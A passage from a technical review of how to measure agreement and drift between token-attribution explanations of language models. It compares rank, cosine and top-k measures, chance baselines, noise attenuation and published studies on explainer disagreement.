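| Pearson correlation | $\dfrac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$ | Multiplying all scores by a positive number, or adding the same number to all |
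| Cosine similarity | $\dfrac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$ | Multiplying all scores by a positive number |
| Top-k overlap | $\dfrac{\lvert A_k \cap B_k \rvert}{k}$ | Any that keep the same $k$ tokens on top, in whatever order |
| Jaccard similarity | $\dfrac{\lvert A_k \cap B_k \rvert}{\lvert A_k \cup B_k \rvert}$ | The same as top-k overlap |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | $\tfrac12\sum_i p_i \log_2 \dfrac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i \log_2 \dfrac{q_i}{m_i}$ | The signs and the total size of the scores |

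In the Spearman formula, $d_i$ is the difference between the token's two ranks. (Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation applied to ranks, as Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues note in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023).) In the Kendall formula, $C$ is the number of token pairs in the same order at both checkpoints, and $D$ is the number in opposite orders. $A_k$ and $B_k$ are the sets of the $k$ highest-scoring tokens at the two checkpoints. Overlap and Jaccard similarity carry the same information, because an overlap of $o$ always gives a Jaccard similarity of $o/(2-o)$. In the last row, $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the token's shares of the total and $m_i$ is their average. Jensen–Shannon divergence is already a distance, equal to 0 for identical shares and 1 if no token has a share in both lists.

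*Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Kendall correlation as more sensitive to local inversions than Spearman correlation, and the formulas confirm this. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking of a 20-token sentence lowers Kendall correlation by 0.011 and Spearman by 0.0015. Swapping the top and bottom tokens lowers Kendall by 0.39 and Spearman by 0.54. Spearman falls further in this case because it squares the differences in rank.

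Papers also turn similarity into distance in different ways. *MCIR* (2026) uses half of one minus the Kendall correlation, so two unrelated rankings are 0.5 apart on average. Dhayalkar uses one minus the correlation, which would put them 1 apart.

### Seven tokens

Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder (2022), in *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree*, invented scores A and B below to show how two explainers can disagree about one model. The arithmetic is the same if A and B come from two checkpoints. Row C is an additional invented case that ranks the tokens in the same order as A.

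| | The | old | Japanese | movie | Rashomon | is | great. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1.00 |

Between A and B, "great." keeps by far the largest share of the total (83% in A and 79% in B), while the other six tokens reverse their order. Of the 21 pairs of tokens, the 6 that include "great." keep their order and the other 15 reverse, so Kendall correlation is $(6-15)/21 = -0.43$. The squared rank differences add up to 70, so Spearman correlation is $1 - 420/336 = -0.25$. In the cosine formula, the product for "great." is 0.80 and the other six products add only 0.0056.

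| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | −0.25 | 1 |
| Kendall | −0.43 | 1 |
| Pearson | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Cosine | 0.995 | 0.60 |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.33 | 1 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The drift from A to B is therefore 1.25 by Spearman correlation and 0.005 by cosine similarity. From A to C, the share of "great." drops from 83% to 20%, and a model that relied on one word now seems to rely on all seven. The drift from A to C is 0.40 by cosine similarity, but 0 by Spearman, Kendall and top-k overlap for every $k$.

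Pearson correlation can miss this kind of flattening too. If four tokens go from shares of 10, 20, 30 and 40% to shares of 22, 24, 26 and 28%, the Pearson correlation is exactly 1, because the new shares are a linear function of the old ones. Cosine similarity is 0.95. Removing "great." changes the Pearson correlation between A and B from 0.99 to −1.

Jukić and colleagues regard the six small scores as irrelevant and so prefer Pearson correlation, a preference that other researchers dispute. Pearson correlation is clearly the right choice for someone who wants to know whether the model still relies on "great." But saturated tokens can have large effects despite small scores, so the reordering of the lower ranks might still be worth knowing about.

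Measures can disagree as widely on real explanations. In *The Effect of Similarity Measures on Accurate Stability Estimates*, Burger, Walter and Le (2024) changed two words in a patient's description of heartburn and compared the LIME explanations before and after. LIME fits a simple model to a classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. "Heartburn" remained the top-ranked word, but the similarity ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 depending on the measure. They then searched for synonyms that would push the similarity below 50%. On short tweets, the search succeeded every time when they measured similarity with their version of Kendall, 88% of the time with Jaccard similarity, and never with a Jaccard similarity weighted by the original scores.

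Their conclusion that Kendall is too sensitive to be useful needs a caveat, because their formula counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, which is not the usual definition. If the last of 20 words moves to the top, every word changes position and their measure falls to zero, whereas ordinary Kendall correlation falls only to 0.8.

### The choice of k

Top-k overlap matches how people read attributions. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. They typically looked at the top 5 to 10. Of the 25, 24 thought that raw values from different explainers were not comparable. That objection is weaker when the same explainer is applied to two checkpoints, although the size of the scores can still change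 with the model's confidence.

The trouble is that overlap depends heavily on $k$, as A and B show:

| $k$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of A and B | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Lowest possible | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 5/6 | 1 |
| Average for random orders | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 1 |

The overlap of 5/6 at $k=6$ is the lowest value possible, though it looks like strong agreement. Two sets of six tokens from a seven-token sentence must share at least five. The two attributions disagree as much as they can at every $k$ from 4 to 6, so the rise from 1/4 to 5/6 comes only from the increase in $k$.

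Rank-biased overlap avoids a single cut-off by averaging the overlaps at every $k$, with more weight on small $k$. A parameter $p$ sets how fast the weights shrink. For A and B the result is 0.73 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.76 with $p = 6/7$, the value that *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) would use for seven features. Random orders would average 0.28 with $p = 0.5$ and 0.66 with $p = 6/7$. So the choice of $p$ hardly changes the similarity here, but it reduces the margin over random orders from 0.45 to 0.10. *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?* (2025) uses a version with equal weights, which gives 0.65 for A and B, against 0.57 for random orders.

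### Chance and sentence length

A similarity is hard to interpret without knowing the typical value for two unrelated attributions. Spearman and Kendall correlations average zero in that case, a drift of 1, but the values for single sentences vary widely. For random orders of $n$ tokens, the standard deviation of Spearman correlation is $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is 0.41 for seven tokens and 0.23 for twenty. The −0.25 between A and B is therefore well within the range expected by chance.

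Random top-k sets from a list of n tokens share a fraction $k/n$ of their tokens on average. Two random top quarters therefore overlap by 1/4, which gives a Jaccard similarity of $0.25/1.75 = 1/7$, so a Jaccard distance of 0.86 between top quarters is expected by chance. (This is exact only for long lists. In a 20-token sentence the average similarity is about 0.15.) The distance of about 0.9 between months in *LAMDA* could mean something quite different, because it is measured on the top 100 features. At that distance, two months share about 18 of their top 100 features, whereas random sets would share only two or three if there were 4,000 features in all.

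Sentence length matters for the same reason. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) calls this sentence length bias and uses texts of 5 to 113 tokens. With $k=4$, the overlap in the shortest text can't fall below 3/4, while two random top-4 sets in the longest would overlap by about 0.04 on average. This bias is the same at every checkpoint if the probe set is fixed, so it distorts the level of a drift curve more than its direction, but it makes levels from different datasets hard to compare.

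With rank correlations, the same swap matters less in a longer sentence. When "I" and "the" traded places in a four-token sentence, Spearman drift was 0.2, but swapping two adjacent ranks in a 20-token sentence gives a drift of only 0.0015. Weak correlations are also more likely to be statistically significant in longer texts. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), the fraction of texts with a significant Kendall correlation between two kinds of importance score depended largely on their length. A Kendall correlation of 0.1 is about two standard deviations from chance in a 200-token text but well under one in a 20-token text. Significance here means only that the similarity is unlikely to be zero, not that the attributions are alike.

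Cosine similarity has a chance level of zero only if the scores keep their signs. Suppose the scores of two unrelated attributions come from a normal distribution centred on zero. Taking absolute values raises their expected cosine similarity for long texts from 0 to $2/\pi$, about 0.64, because products of positive numbers can't cancel. Unrelated attributions would then show a drift of 0.36, which a reader used to Spearman drift might take for moderate stability. *Towards Understanding the Effectiveness of Attention Mechanism* (2021) compares attention weights with importance scores on 10,000 images. Most images had a Kendall correlation of 0.05 and a cosine similarity above 0.7. The paper interprets both as weak consistency, which is reasonable because 0.7 may be little better than chance for lists of positive numbers.

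Hwang and colleagues compared differences between SHAP explanations with random reference levels. SHAP averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features. They ran it five times on the same models, with different samples of background data. On a credit dataset, the top three features differed by more than the random reference in 10 to 65% of comparisons, depending on the model and sampling method. The straight-line distance between the lists of scores exceeded its reference in almost no comparisons. Some of this contrast may come from the references. The distance reference randomly divides a total of 0.4 among the features, whatever the total in the actual explanation, so an explanation with small scores could hardly exceed it even if its ranking changed completely. An analyst can avoid assuming a total by shuffling the actual scores among the tokens of each sentence and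 recomputing the similarity.

### Special tokens, ties and signs

Shuffling would not expose every problem, though, because some tokens score highly in every sentence. Suppose the four words' shares in "I hate the movie" go from 5, 60, 10 and 25% to 60, 5, 25 and 10%. Their order reverses, with "hate" dropping from first place to last. Suppose also that a marker for the start of the text scores 2 at both checkpoints, twice the four words' combined score.

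| Drift | Words only | With the marker |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| Pearson | 1.76 | 0.12 |
| Cosine | 0.75 | 0.07 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.44 | 0.15 |

If a special token always gets a large score, Pearson correlation and cosine similarity can stay high even when the evidence from the other tokens completely reverses. Spearman correlation is less affected, and one extra token would barely change it in a longer sentence. Leaving out special tokens, as Tan and colleagues did, solves the problem for all these measures. Ordinary punctuation can cause the same problem if it always gets a large score.

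Tied scores are a problem for the rank measures. If only "hate" has a nonzero score in "I hate the movie", as happens with "I love the movie" as the reference, then three of the six pairs are ties. The Kendall formula above counts ties as neither agreement nor disagreement, so this attribution has a correlation of only 0.5 with itself, and therefore a drift of 0.5. *MCIR* uses a corrected version called tau-b, which divides by the number of untied pairs and gives a correlation of 1. For Spearman correlation, Schwarzschild and colleagues give tied tokens the average of their ranks. Top-k sets have no similar correction when a tie falls across the cut-off, and a program that always picks the earlier token will create some overlap between unrelated attributions.

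Near-ties are probably more common, and neither correction helps with them. Scores of 0.000001 and 0.000002 get different ranks even if the difference is a rounding error. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) rejects Kendall correlation because the ranking of such low-scoring words adds significant noise, and uses Pearson correlation and Jensen–Shannon divergence instead. Rounding the scores before ranking them would turn many near-ties into ties, which tau-b can handle.

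Absolute values also hide changes of sign. Schwarzschild and colleagues, who rank scores by size without the sign, give an example of two attributions with a Spearman correlation of 1.00 but a Pearson correlation of −0.83. Jensen–Shannon divergence can never detect a change of sign, because it compares shares, which can't be negative. For top-k sets, Krishna and colleagues use a measure called sign agreement, which counts only the shared tokens that also have the same sign. If a ranking keeps the signs, however, the strongest evidence against the label comes last, behind all the tokens that hardly matter.

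### Why a noisier explainer shows more drift

Even with a suitable measure, noise in the scores lowers correlations. The psychologist Charles Spearman, after whom the rank correlation is named, described this effect, called attenuation, in 1904. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017), in *The reliability paradox*, give the formula in this form:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{R_a R_b}$$

$R_a$ and $R_b$ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, meaning the fraction of each set's variance between tokens that is real rather than noise. The formula follows from the definition of Pearson correlation. Independent noise cancels out on average in the numerator, which multiplies the two checkpoints' scores together, but it increases the denominator by adding to the variance of each set.

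Suppose the true correlation between two checkpoints is 0.9, so the true drift is 0.1. If both attributions have a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is $0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.54$ and the observed drift is 0.46. If both have a reliability of 0.9, the observed drift is 0.19.

| True correlation | Drift at reliability 0.6 | Drift at reliability 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
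| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

With an explainer reliability of 0.6, a model that hasn't changed would show a drift of 0.40. A drift of 0.46 could therefore mean a small change measured with a noisy explainer or a large change measured with a good one. Adding sentences to the probe set makes the average drift more precise, but it doesn't remove the bias from explainer noise.

Reliability can also change during training. If it rises from 0.6 to 0.9 while the true correlation between neighbouring checkpoints stays at 0.9, the drift curve falls from 0.46 to 0.19. An analyst would probably conclude that the model's reasoning had stabilized. Reliability can also fall, which raises the curve even with the same true correlation. Hedge and colleagues stress that reliability depends on how much the true values differ as well as on the amount of noise. When all the words in a sentence matter about equally,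 even a little noise makes reliability low.

*Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) sets out the assumptions behind the formula. The noise at each checkpoint must be added to the true scores, average zero, and be independent of both the true scores and the noise at the other checkpoint. The formula holds for Pearson correlation over many tokens. It is only a rough guide for rank correlations, and it doesn't apply to cosine similarity or top-k overlap.

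Independence between checkpoints is the assumption most likely to fail. Two neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same parameters, and the explainer processes exactly the same sentences, so it may well make similar errors both times. Saccenti and colleagues show that positively correlated errors can raise the correlation above its true value. If both checkpoints have the same amount of noise, their formula becomes

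$$r_{\text{observed}} = \frac{r_{\text{true}} + \gamma^2}{1 + \xi^2 + \gamma^2}$$

where $\gamma^2$ is the variance of the shared noise and $\xi^2$ that of the independent noise, both relative to the variance of the true scores. A reliability of 0.6 means that the two add up to 2/3. With a true correlation of 0.9, the drift is 0.46 if none of the noise is shared, 0.26 if half of it is, and 0.06 if all of it is. The last figure is below the true drift of 0.10. An explainer that makes the same large mistakes at every checkpoint can make a model look more stable than it is.

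An analyst can correct for attenuation by dividing the observed correlation by $\sqrt{R_a R_b}$, but must first estimate the reliabilities $R_a$ and $R_b$. *Accounting for Experimental Noise*, a study of gene activity in yeast, estimates them from the correlation between repeated measurements. For SmoothGrad, one could repeat the calculation with fresh noise. Gradient×input gives the same scores every time, so repeating it would give an estimated reliability of 1, even if the scores are a poor guide to what the model uses. Comparing models trained with different random seeds gives some idea of the variation, but it mixes noise in the scores with real differences between the models.

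The correction is also unstable when reliabilities are low. In a simulation based on psychological tests, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* found corrected correlations between 0.38 and 1.72 when the true value was 0.80. A corrected value above 1 would imply negative drift, which is impossible. It is safer to report the observed drift next to the drift that noise alone would produce.

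## Comparisons of explainers on one fixed text model

Two explainers often rank the words of a sentence very differently, even for the same model. Researchers first measured this on small classifiers, during a debate over attention weights, which control how much information a model takes from each token. In 2019, *Attention is not Explanation* argued that these weights do not explain a model's output, partly because they correlated weakly with gradient-based scores. That argument assumes that good explainers normally agree.

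### Experiments on classifiers, 2021 to 2023

In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption on DistilBERT and on an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word. They trained three copies of each model on each of five datasets and explained 500 test examples per copy. Besides attention, LIME and Integrated Gradients, they used DeepLIFT, which compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input. They also used two approximations of SHAP values: Grad-SHAP, which builds on Integrated Gradients, and Deep-SHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT. The table gives their average Kendall correlations for single film-review sentences (SST-2) and for pairs of sentences where the model judges whether one implies the other (SNLI).

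| Explainers compared | DistilBERT, SST-2 | DistilBERT, SNLI | LSTM, SST-2 | LSTM, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Grad-SHAP and Deep-SHAP | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Integrated Gradients and LIME | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
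| Integrated Gradients and attention | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.26 |

Explainers that share a method agree most on both models, but the model and the task matter at least as much as the choice of explainers. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT are nearly interchangeable for an LSTM that reads single sentences, but almost unrelated for DistilBERT. Attention correlates weakly with Integrated Gradients in every case, but so does DeepLIFT on DistilBERT, so a low correlation is hardly evidence against attention in particular.

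Krishna and colleagues compared six explainers on an LSTM that sorts news texts into four topics with 91% accuracy. They looked at the top 11 words, about a quarter of an average text. The plain gradient and gradient×input shared 61% of their top words, compared with about 25% expected by chance. Rank agreement, the fraction of top words that two explainers put in exactly the same position, was below 0.1 for most pairs. This measure is very strict. If two explainers rank the same 11 words in the same order, except that one puts the other's first word last, rank agreement is zero because every word has a different position.

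The gradient-based explainers in that experiment correlated better with each other than with LIME or KernelSHAP, which both work by altering the text. A year later, Kamp and colleagues found a different pattern on a DistilBERT model that classifies how two sentences are related. LIME and Partition SHAP, which also alters the text, agreed best, while every comparison that involved Integrated Gradients or gradient×input was in the group with the least agreement. So an analyst cannot assume that explainers that agree on one model will also agree on a new one.

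Two studies can find different levels of agreement between the same two explainers on the same type of model, so knowing which explainers were compared is not enough to predict how well they will agree. Like Neely and colleagues, Jukić and colleagues explained DistilBERT and an LSTM on the SST film-review sentences, using the same division into training and test data and the same software library, Captum. Their average Kendall correlation between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP was 0.31 on DistilBERT and 0.70 on the LSTM, compared with 0.50 and 0.97 in Neely and colleagues' study. Some of the difference may arise because each team trained its own models, and the rest could come from the explainers' settings. For example, Grad-SHAP uses randomly drawn points, and drawing fewer of them adds noise, which lowers the correlation.

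An average correlation over several pairs of explainers can overstate agreement if two of the explainers are nearly identical. On the LSTM, DeepLIFT and Deep-SHAP had a correlation of 1.00 on all four datasets that Jukić and colleagues used, so they were in effect one explainer. The average Kendall correlation of 0.52 that Jukić and colleagues report for one dataset includes this pair and in effect counts every other explainer's comparison with DeepLIFT twice. Removing one of the two lowers the average to 0.45.

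### A conclusion that reverses with the measure

On DistilBERT, the scores from Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP have a Kendall correlation of 0.31 and a Pearson correlation of 0.54. Jukić and colleagues found higher Pearson than Kendall values in all such comparisons, except where both were 1, and took this as a sign that Kendall correlation penalizes trivial differences between words of similar importance.

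Most of the gap, however, is probably a difference in scale. If two lists of scores follow a joint normal distribution with Pearson correlation $r$, their expected Kendall correlation is

$$\tau = \frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$$

A Pearson correlation of 0.54 then corresponds to a Kendall correlation of 0.36, fairly close to the observed 0.31. The formula is only a rough guide because attribution scores are not normally distributed, but it shows that a Pearson correlation of 0.54 and a Kendall correlation of 0.31 can reflect nearly the same degree of agreement. This may also explain why Neely and colleagues mention in a footnote that Pearson and Spearman correlations gave similar results.

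A difference in scale cannot reverse a comparison, because $\tau$ in this formula always rises with $r$. Jukić and colleagues nevertheless have results that do reverse. They suspected that explainers disagree because a model's internal vectors for different tokens are too alike, which makes it hard to trace the output back to one token. So they retrained the models with a penalty on conicity, the average similarity between each token's internal vector $h_i$ and the mean vector $\bar h$ of the sentence's $T$ tokens:

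$$\text{conicity} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos(h_i, \bar h)$$

They also tried a penalty called tying, which keeps each internal vector close to the embedding of its own token. The table gives the average agreement between explainers on the LSTM for the datasets SUBJ, where the model separates subjective from objective sentences, and IMDB, a set of film reviews.

| Training | SUBJ, Kendall | SUBJ, Pearson | IMDB, Kendall | IMDB, Pearson |
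|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| Conicity penalty | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Tying penalty | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

On SUBJ, the conicity penalty lowers agreement between explainers when measured by Kendall correlation but raises it when measured by Pearson correlation. On IMDB it does the opposite. One possible reason is that on SUBJ the explainers' scores became more similar for the few words with large scores, while their rankings of the other words became less similar, and that the reverse happened on IMDB.

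The reversals are small, between 0.04 and 0.08, and the published significance tests do not cover them, because those tests mark a version of the model only when it beats both others. Some of this may be chance variation between training runs, although each figure is an average over five. The tying penalty raises agreement on both datasets under both Kendall and Pearson correlation. For the conicity penalty, a researcher who used only one measure could have reached either conclusion, depending on the measure.

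### The dispute over how to measure agreement

Neely and colleagues concluded that researchers should stop using rank correlation to judge attention-based explanations. They cited the low correlations among established explainers and argued that similar explanations can have unrelated rankings. In one of their film-review examples, almost every explainer highlights the word "technically", yet the average Kendall correlation between their rankings is 0.01. They also doubted that a single ideal ranking exists. If two words in a pair of sentences contradict each other, there may be no fact about which matters more.

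Jukić and colleagues accept the argument about similar explanations, and their seven-token example makes the same point. They propose still measuring agreement, but with Pearson correlation. They reject the doubt about an ideal ranking because they think a trained model can have only one correct ranking for each decision.

Pearson correlation uses the sizes of the scores, which 96% of the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues considered not comparable between explainers. They pointed out that LIME gives the coefficients of a linear model, while SHAP values add up to a probability. Pearson correlation partly addresses this objection because it ignores differences in units, but it still depends on the relative gaps between scores. For example, if one explainer's scores are all positive and another's are their squares, both rank the words identically, but the Pearson correlation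 is usually below 1.

Most of the interviewees looked at the top features instead, which requires choosing the number to compare, $k$. Kamp and colleagues set $k$ separately for each attribution by selecting every token that scores higher than both its neighbours and above the sentence average. On sentence pairs with an average of 21 tokens, this rule selected about 4.5 tokens for Partition SHAP and 7.3 for Integrated Gradients, while human annotators had marked about four.

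This improved agreement mainly for gradient×input, and mainly in comparison with very small fixed values of $k$. Summed over its comparisons with other explainers, the gain for gradient×input was 0.10 over a fixed $k$ of 1, but 0.02 over a $k$ of 4 and nothing over a $k$ above 5. Part of the gain may come simply from selecting more tokens, since agreement tends to rise with $k$. The scale of their measure also makes agreement look high. For each token that at least one explainer selects, they compute the fraction of explainers that select it, and then average these fractions. For two explainers whose top-$k$ sets have an overlap of $o$, the result is

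$$\text{agreement} = \frac{1}{2 - o}$$

so two explainers with no selected tokens in common still score 0.5.

The rule also has a disadvantage for language, because it can never select two neighbouring tokens. In "not good", it can select at most one of the words. If "not" scores slightly higher at one checkpoint and "good" at the next, the selected word would switch, and a comparison over time would record a change. A fixed $k$ of 2 could keep both words.

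### What practitioners do about disagreement

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly worked with explainers. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explainer for the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had encountered disagreements. These figures describe experienced users, not everyone who builds models.

In a separate online survey, Krishna and colleagues asked how people resolve such disagreements. They report that 12 of the 14 participants who said they had encountered disagreements at work (86%) described arbitrary heuristics or no method. Seven of the 12 relied on personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, and five had no way to decide. The other two participants suggested measuring how faithful the explanations were. The percentage is very uncertain with so few people, but even a much lower one would suggest that the choice of explainer often depends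 on habit.

Participants in the survey also saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts criminal risk scores from seven facts about a defendant. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and gradient×input in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned the theory behind a method or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition.

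Relying on intuition is risky when checking whether a model uses the wrong evidence. If a review classifier relies on actors' names, an incorrect attribution that highlights "wonderful" looks more sensible than a correct one that highlights the names. Neely and colleagues still recommend that people check whether explanations agree with human intuition, alongside other tests. An earlier version of their paper, *Order in the Court* (2021), recommended only diagnostic tests, which seems safer.

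Some recent work has the same problem. Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared three explainers on a DistilBERT model trained on film-review sentences. Integrated Gradients highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging", while an attention-based method often emphasised punctuation and the marker at the start of the text. Kancharla considered Integrated Gradients more faithful, partly because the words it highlighted could plausibly have influenced the prediction. But an explainer that highlighted positive adjectives regardless of what the model did would also meet this criterion.

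### Generative language models

A classifier produces one label, but a generative model produces a series of tokens, and each new token becomes part of the input for the next. An analyst therefore has more choices about which output to explain and which tokens can receive a score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) shows that these choices can greatly change the scores from a single explainer. (This is a different Nguyen from the one behind *GRAINS*.) Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", and the analyst wants to explain "noir". If all earlier tokens can receive a score, most of the total goes to "Le chien est", because those words help predict the next word. If only the prompt can receive a score, most of it goes to "black".

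Nguyen then applied Integrated Gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, as it answered 120 factual questions. The model's own earlier words received 29% of the total score and the question 25%. The question may also have determined what those earlier words were, so its lower share doesn't show that it mattered less.

Nguyen also compared attributions of the logit, the log-probability and the probability of the same token, keeping the prompts and the explainer the same. The resulting rankings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. Part of the reason may be that probabilities don't change when all logits rise by the same amount. For instance, a word in the prompt that makes all answers more likely to start with a capital letter could raise the logits of both "Paris" and competing answers. The word would then get a high score for the logit and a low one for the log-probability.

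These Spearman correlations correspond to Kendall correlations of roughly 0.32 to 0.44, under the same normal approximation as before. Jukić and colleagues found Kendall correlations of 0.29 to 0.42 between Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP on DistilBERT. The models and tasks are too different for a close comparison, but changing the output seems able to alter a ranking about as much as switching to a related explainer.

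OLMoE also causes a problem for Integrated Gradients because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. As the input moves from the reference to the real text, the model may switch subnetworks, and its output can jump. Gradients do not capture these jumps, so the scores no longer add up to the total change in output. Nguyen found a much smaller error when the choice of subnetworks stayed fixed along the path. Two studies that both report using Integrated Gradients can therefore also differ in whether they keep the subnetworks fixed.

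Aswani and Shetty (2024), in *Explainable News Summarization*, compared DeepLIFT, LIME, Grad-SHAP and attention on two summarisation models, BART and PEGASUS, with 500 news articles for each. They added up token scores to score each sentence and found that the explainers disagreed substantially. Disagreement fell when they split each article into segments on related topics and explained a summary of each segment separately. Chance could explain some of the drop, because two top-$k$ sets overlap more when drawn from a shorter list. The model also summarises a segment instead of the whole article, so the new attributions do not explain the original summary.

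Related explainers perform alike on some generative models. Tan and colleagues took 60 cases where a language model had chosen a wrong token and masked the highest-scoring input tokens until the model's prediction changed. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP and 2.0 with CP-LRP, another version of layer-wise relevance propagation. Masking eventually changed the prediction in every case with both methods, but sometimes failed with the plain gradient. These results suggest that AttnLRP and CP-LRP are about equally useful for finding a decisive token, but their scores for the rest of the prompt could differ.

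Arora and colleagues compared explainers' rankings of internal components, rather than input tokens, on four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. The explainers that best identified the components that affect the output gave similar rankings, even though they work in different ways. These explainers included AttnLRP, a randomised version of Integrated Gradients, and direct replacement of each component's activity. Weaker gradient-based methods gave different rankings for the blocks that process each token separately, but not for the attention heads, which move information between tokens. If the same holds for input tokens, low average agreement between explainers may partly reflect the inclusion of poor ones.

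An explainer that works on one generative model may fail on another. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes earlier results in which average attention performed nearly as well as a much more computationally intensive method for some models but not for others. Many recent papers therefore test explainers against the model's behaviour rather than against each other. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for example, tests whether the scores from its own explainer and five alternatives are faithful to the behaviour of each of six language models.

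### From agreement to correctness

Agreement between explainers is weaker evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two explainers each identify the most important of 20 tokens in 70% of sentences. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the other 19 tokens, they are right 99% of the time when they agree. If they always make the same mistakes, they always agree but are right only 70% of the time. Integrated Gradients and Grad-SHAP probably share many mistakes because both average gradients taken at points between a reference input and the real one, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between Integrated Gradients and LIME would be.

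Saturation is one reason different explainers can make the same mistake. In the earlier tanh example, gradient×input and SmoothGrad with narrow noise both ranked token 2 first at the second checkpoint, although deleting token 1 would have changed the output about twice as much. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports a possible case in real language models. On a dataset with distracting text, gradient-based and attention-based explainers both had negative scores for alignment with the relevant tokens. This evidence is limited because the paper promotes a competing method, and because two explainers can fail the same test without choosing the same wrong tokens. Still, it is a reason not to trust an attribution just because most explainers agree on it.

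A larger study, *Surrogate Fidelity*, compares models instead of explainers, but it shows that attributions can agree closely without being correct. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) asked language models yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how much attention each sentence received and how much deleting it changed the answer's log-odds. Attention scores agreed closely among five open models, with a median $r^2$ (squared Pearson correlation) of 0.904. But one model's attention scores explained almost none of the variation in another model's deletion effects, with a median $r^2$ of 0.005.

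Deletion effects differ between models, with a median $r^2$ of 0.399, so attention could not be expected to predict them perfectly across models. That value is still far above the 0.005 for attention. Attention probably follows something that is similar in all the models and has little influence on the answer, such as the length or position of a sentence.

Training can even make explainers agree more on a model. Schwarzschild and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewards agreement between the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients, measured by a mixture of Pearson and Spearman correlation. They tested this on small networks for tabular data, not text. On housing data, the proportion of feature pairs that the two explainers put in the same order rose from 87% to 96%. For SmoothGrad and LIME, which were not part of the training objective, it rose from 56%, barely above chance,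 to 79%.

The explainers had not changed, so the higher agreement came from a change in the models. Their outputs became closer to linear, which fits the higher agreement because the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients give proportional scores for each feature when the gradient is constant along the path. But another way of making models more linear, penalizing large weights, hardly improved agreement. Accuracy also fell, by less than two percentage points on a dataset of electricity prices.

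To check whether the explanations had become useless, Schwarzschild and colleagues added random features that could not help with the task. LIME put at least one random feature in its top five for 11.8% of the electricity examples without the agreement term and 9.1% with it. For SmoothGrad on bank data, the figure fell from 43.1% to less than 1%. So the attributions still separated useful features from random ones, sometimes better than before. This doesn't show that they ranked the useful features correctly. Training for agreement also wouldn't help someone who wants to explain an existing model, because it produces a different one.

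### From disagreement to error

Jukić and colleagues assume that a model has only one correct importance ranking for each decision, so two different rankings cannot both be right. They acknowledge that using agreement as a test assumes that most explainers are close to the truth, which they cannot verify. The single-ranking assumption is harder to defend, because the words that matter most for small changes need not be the ones that matter most when deleted. Nguyen makes a similar argument about generative models, where the two attributions for "noir" differ because only one includes the words already generated.

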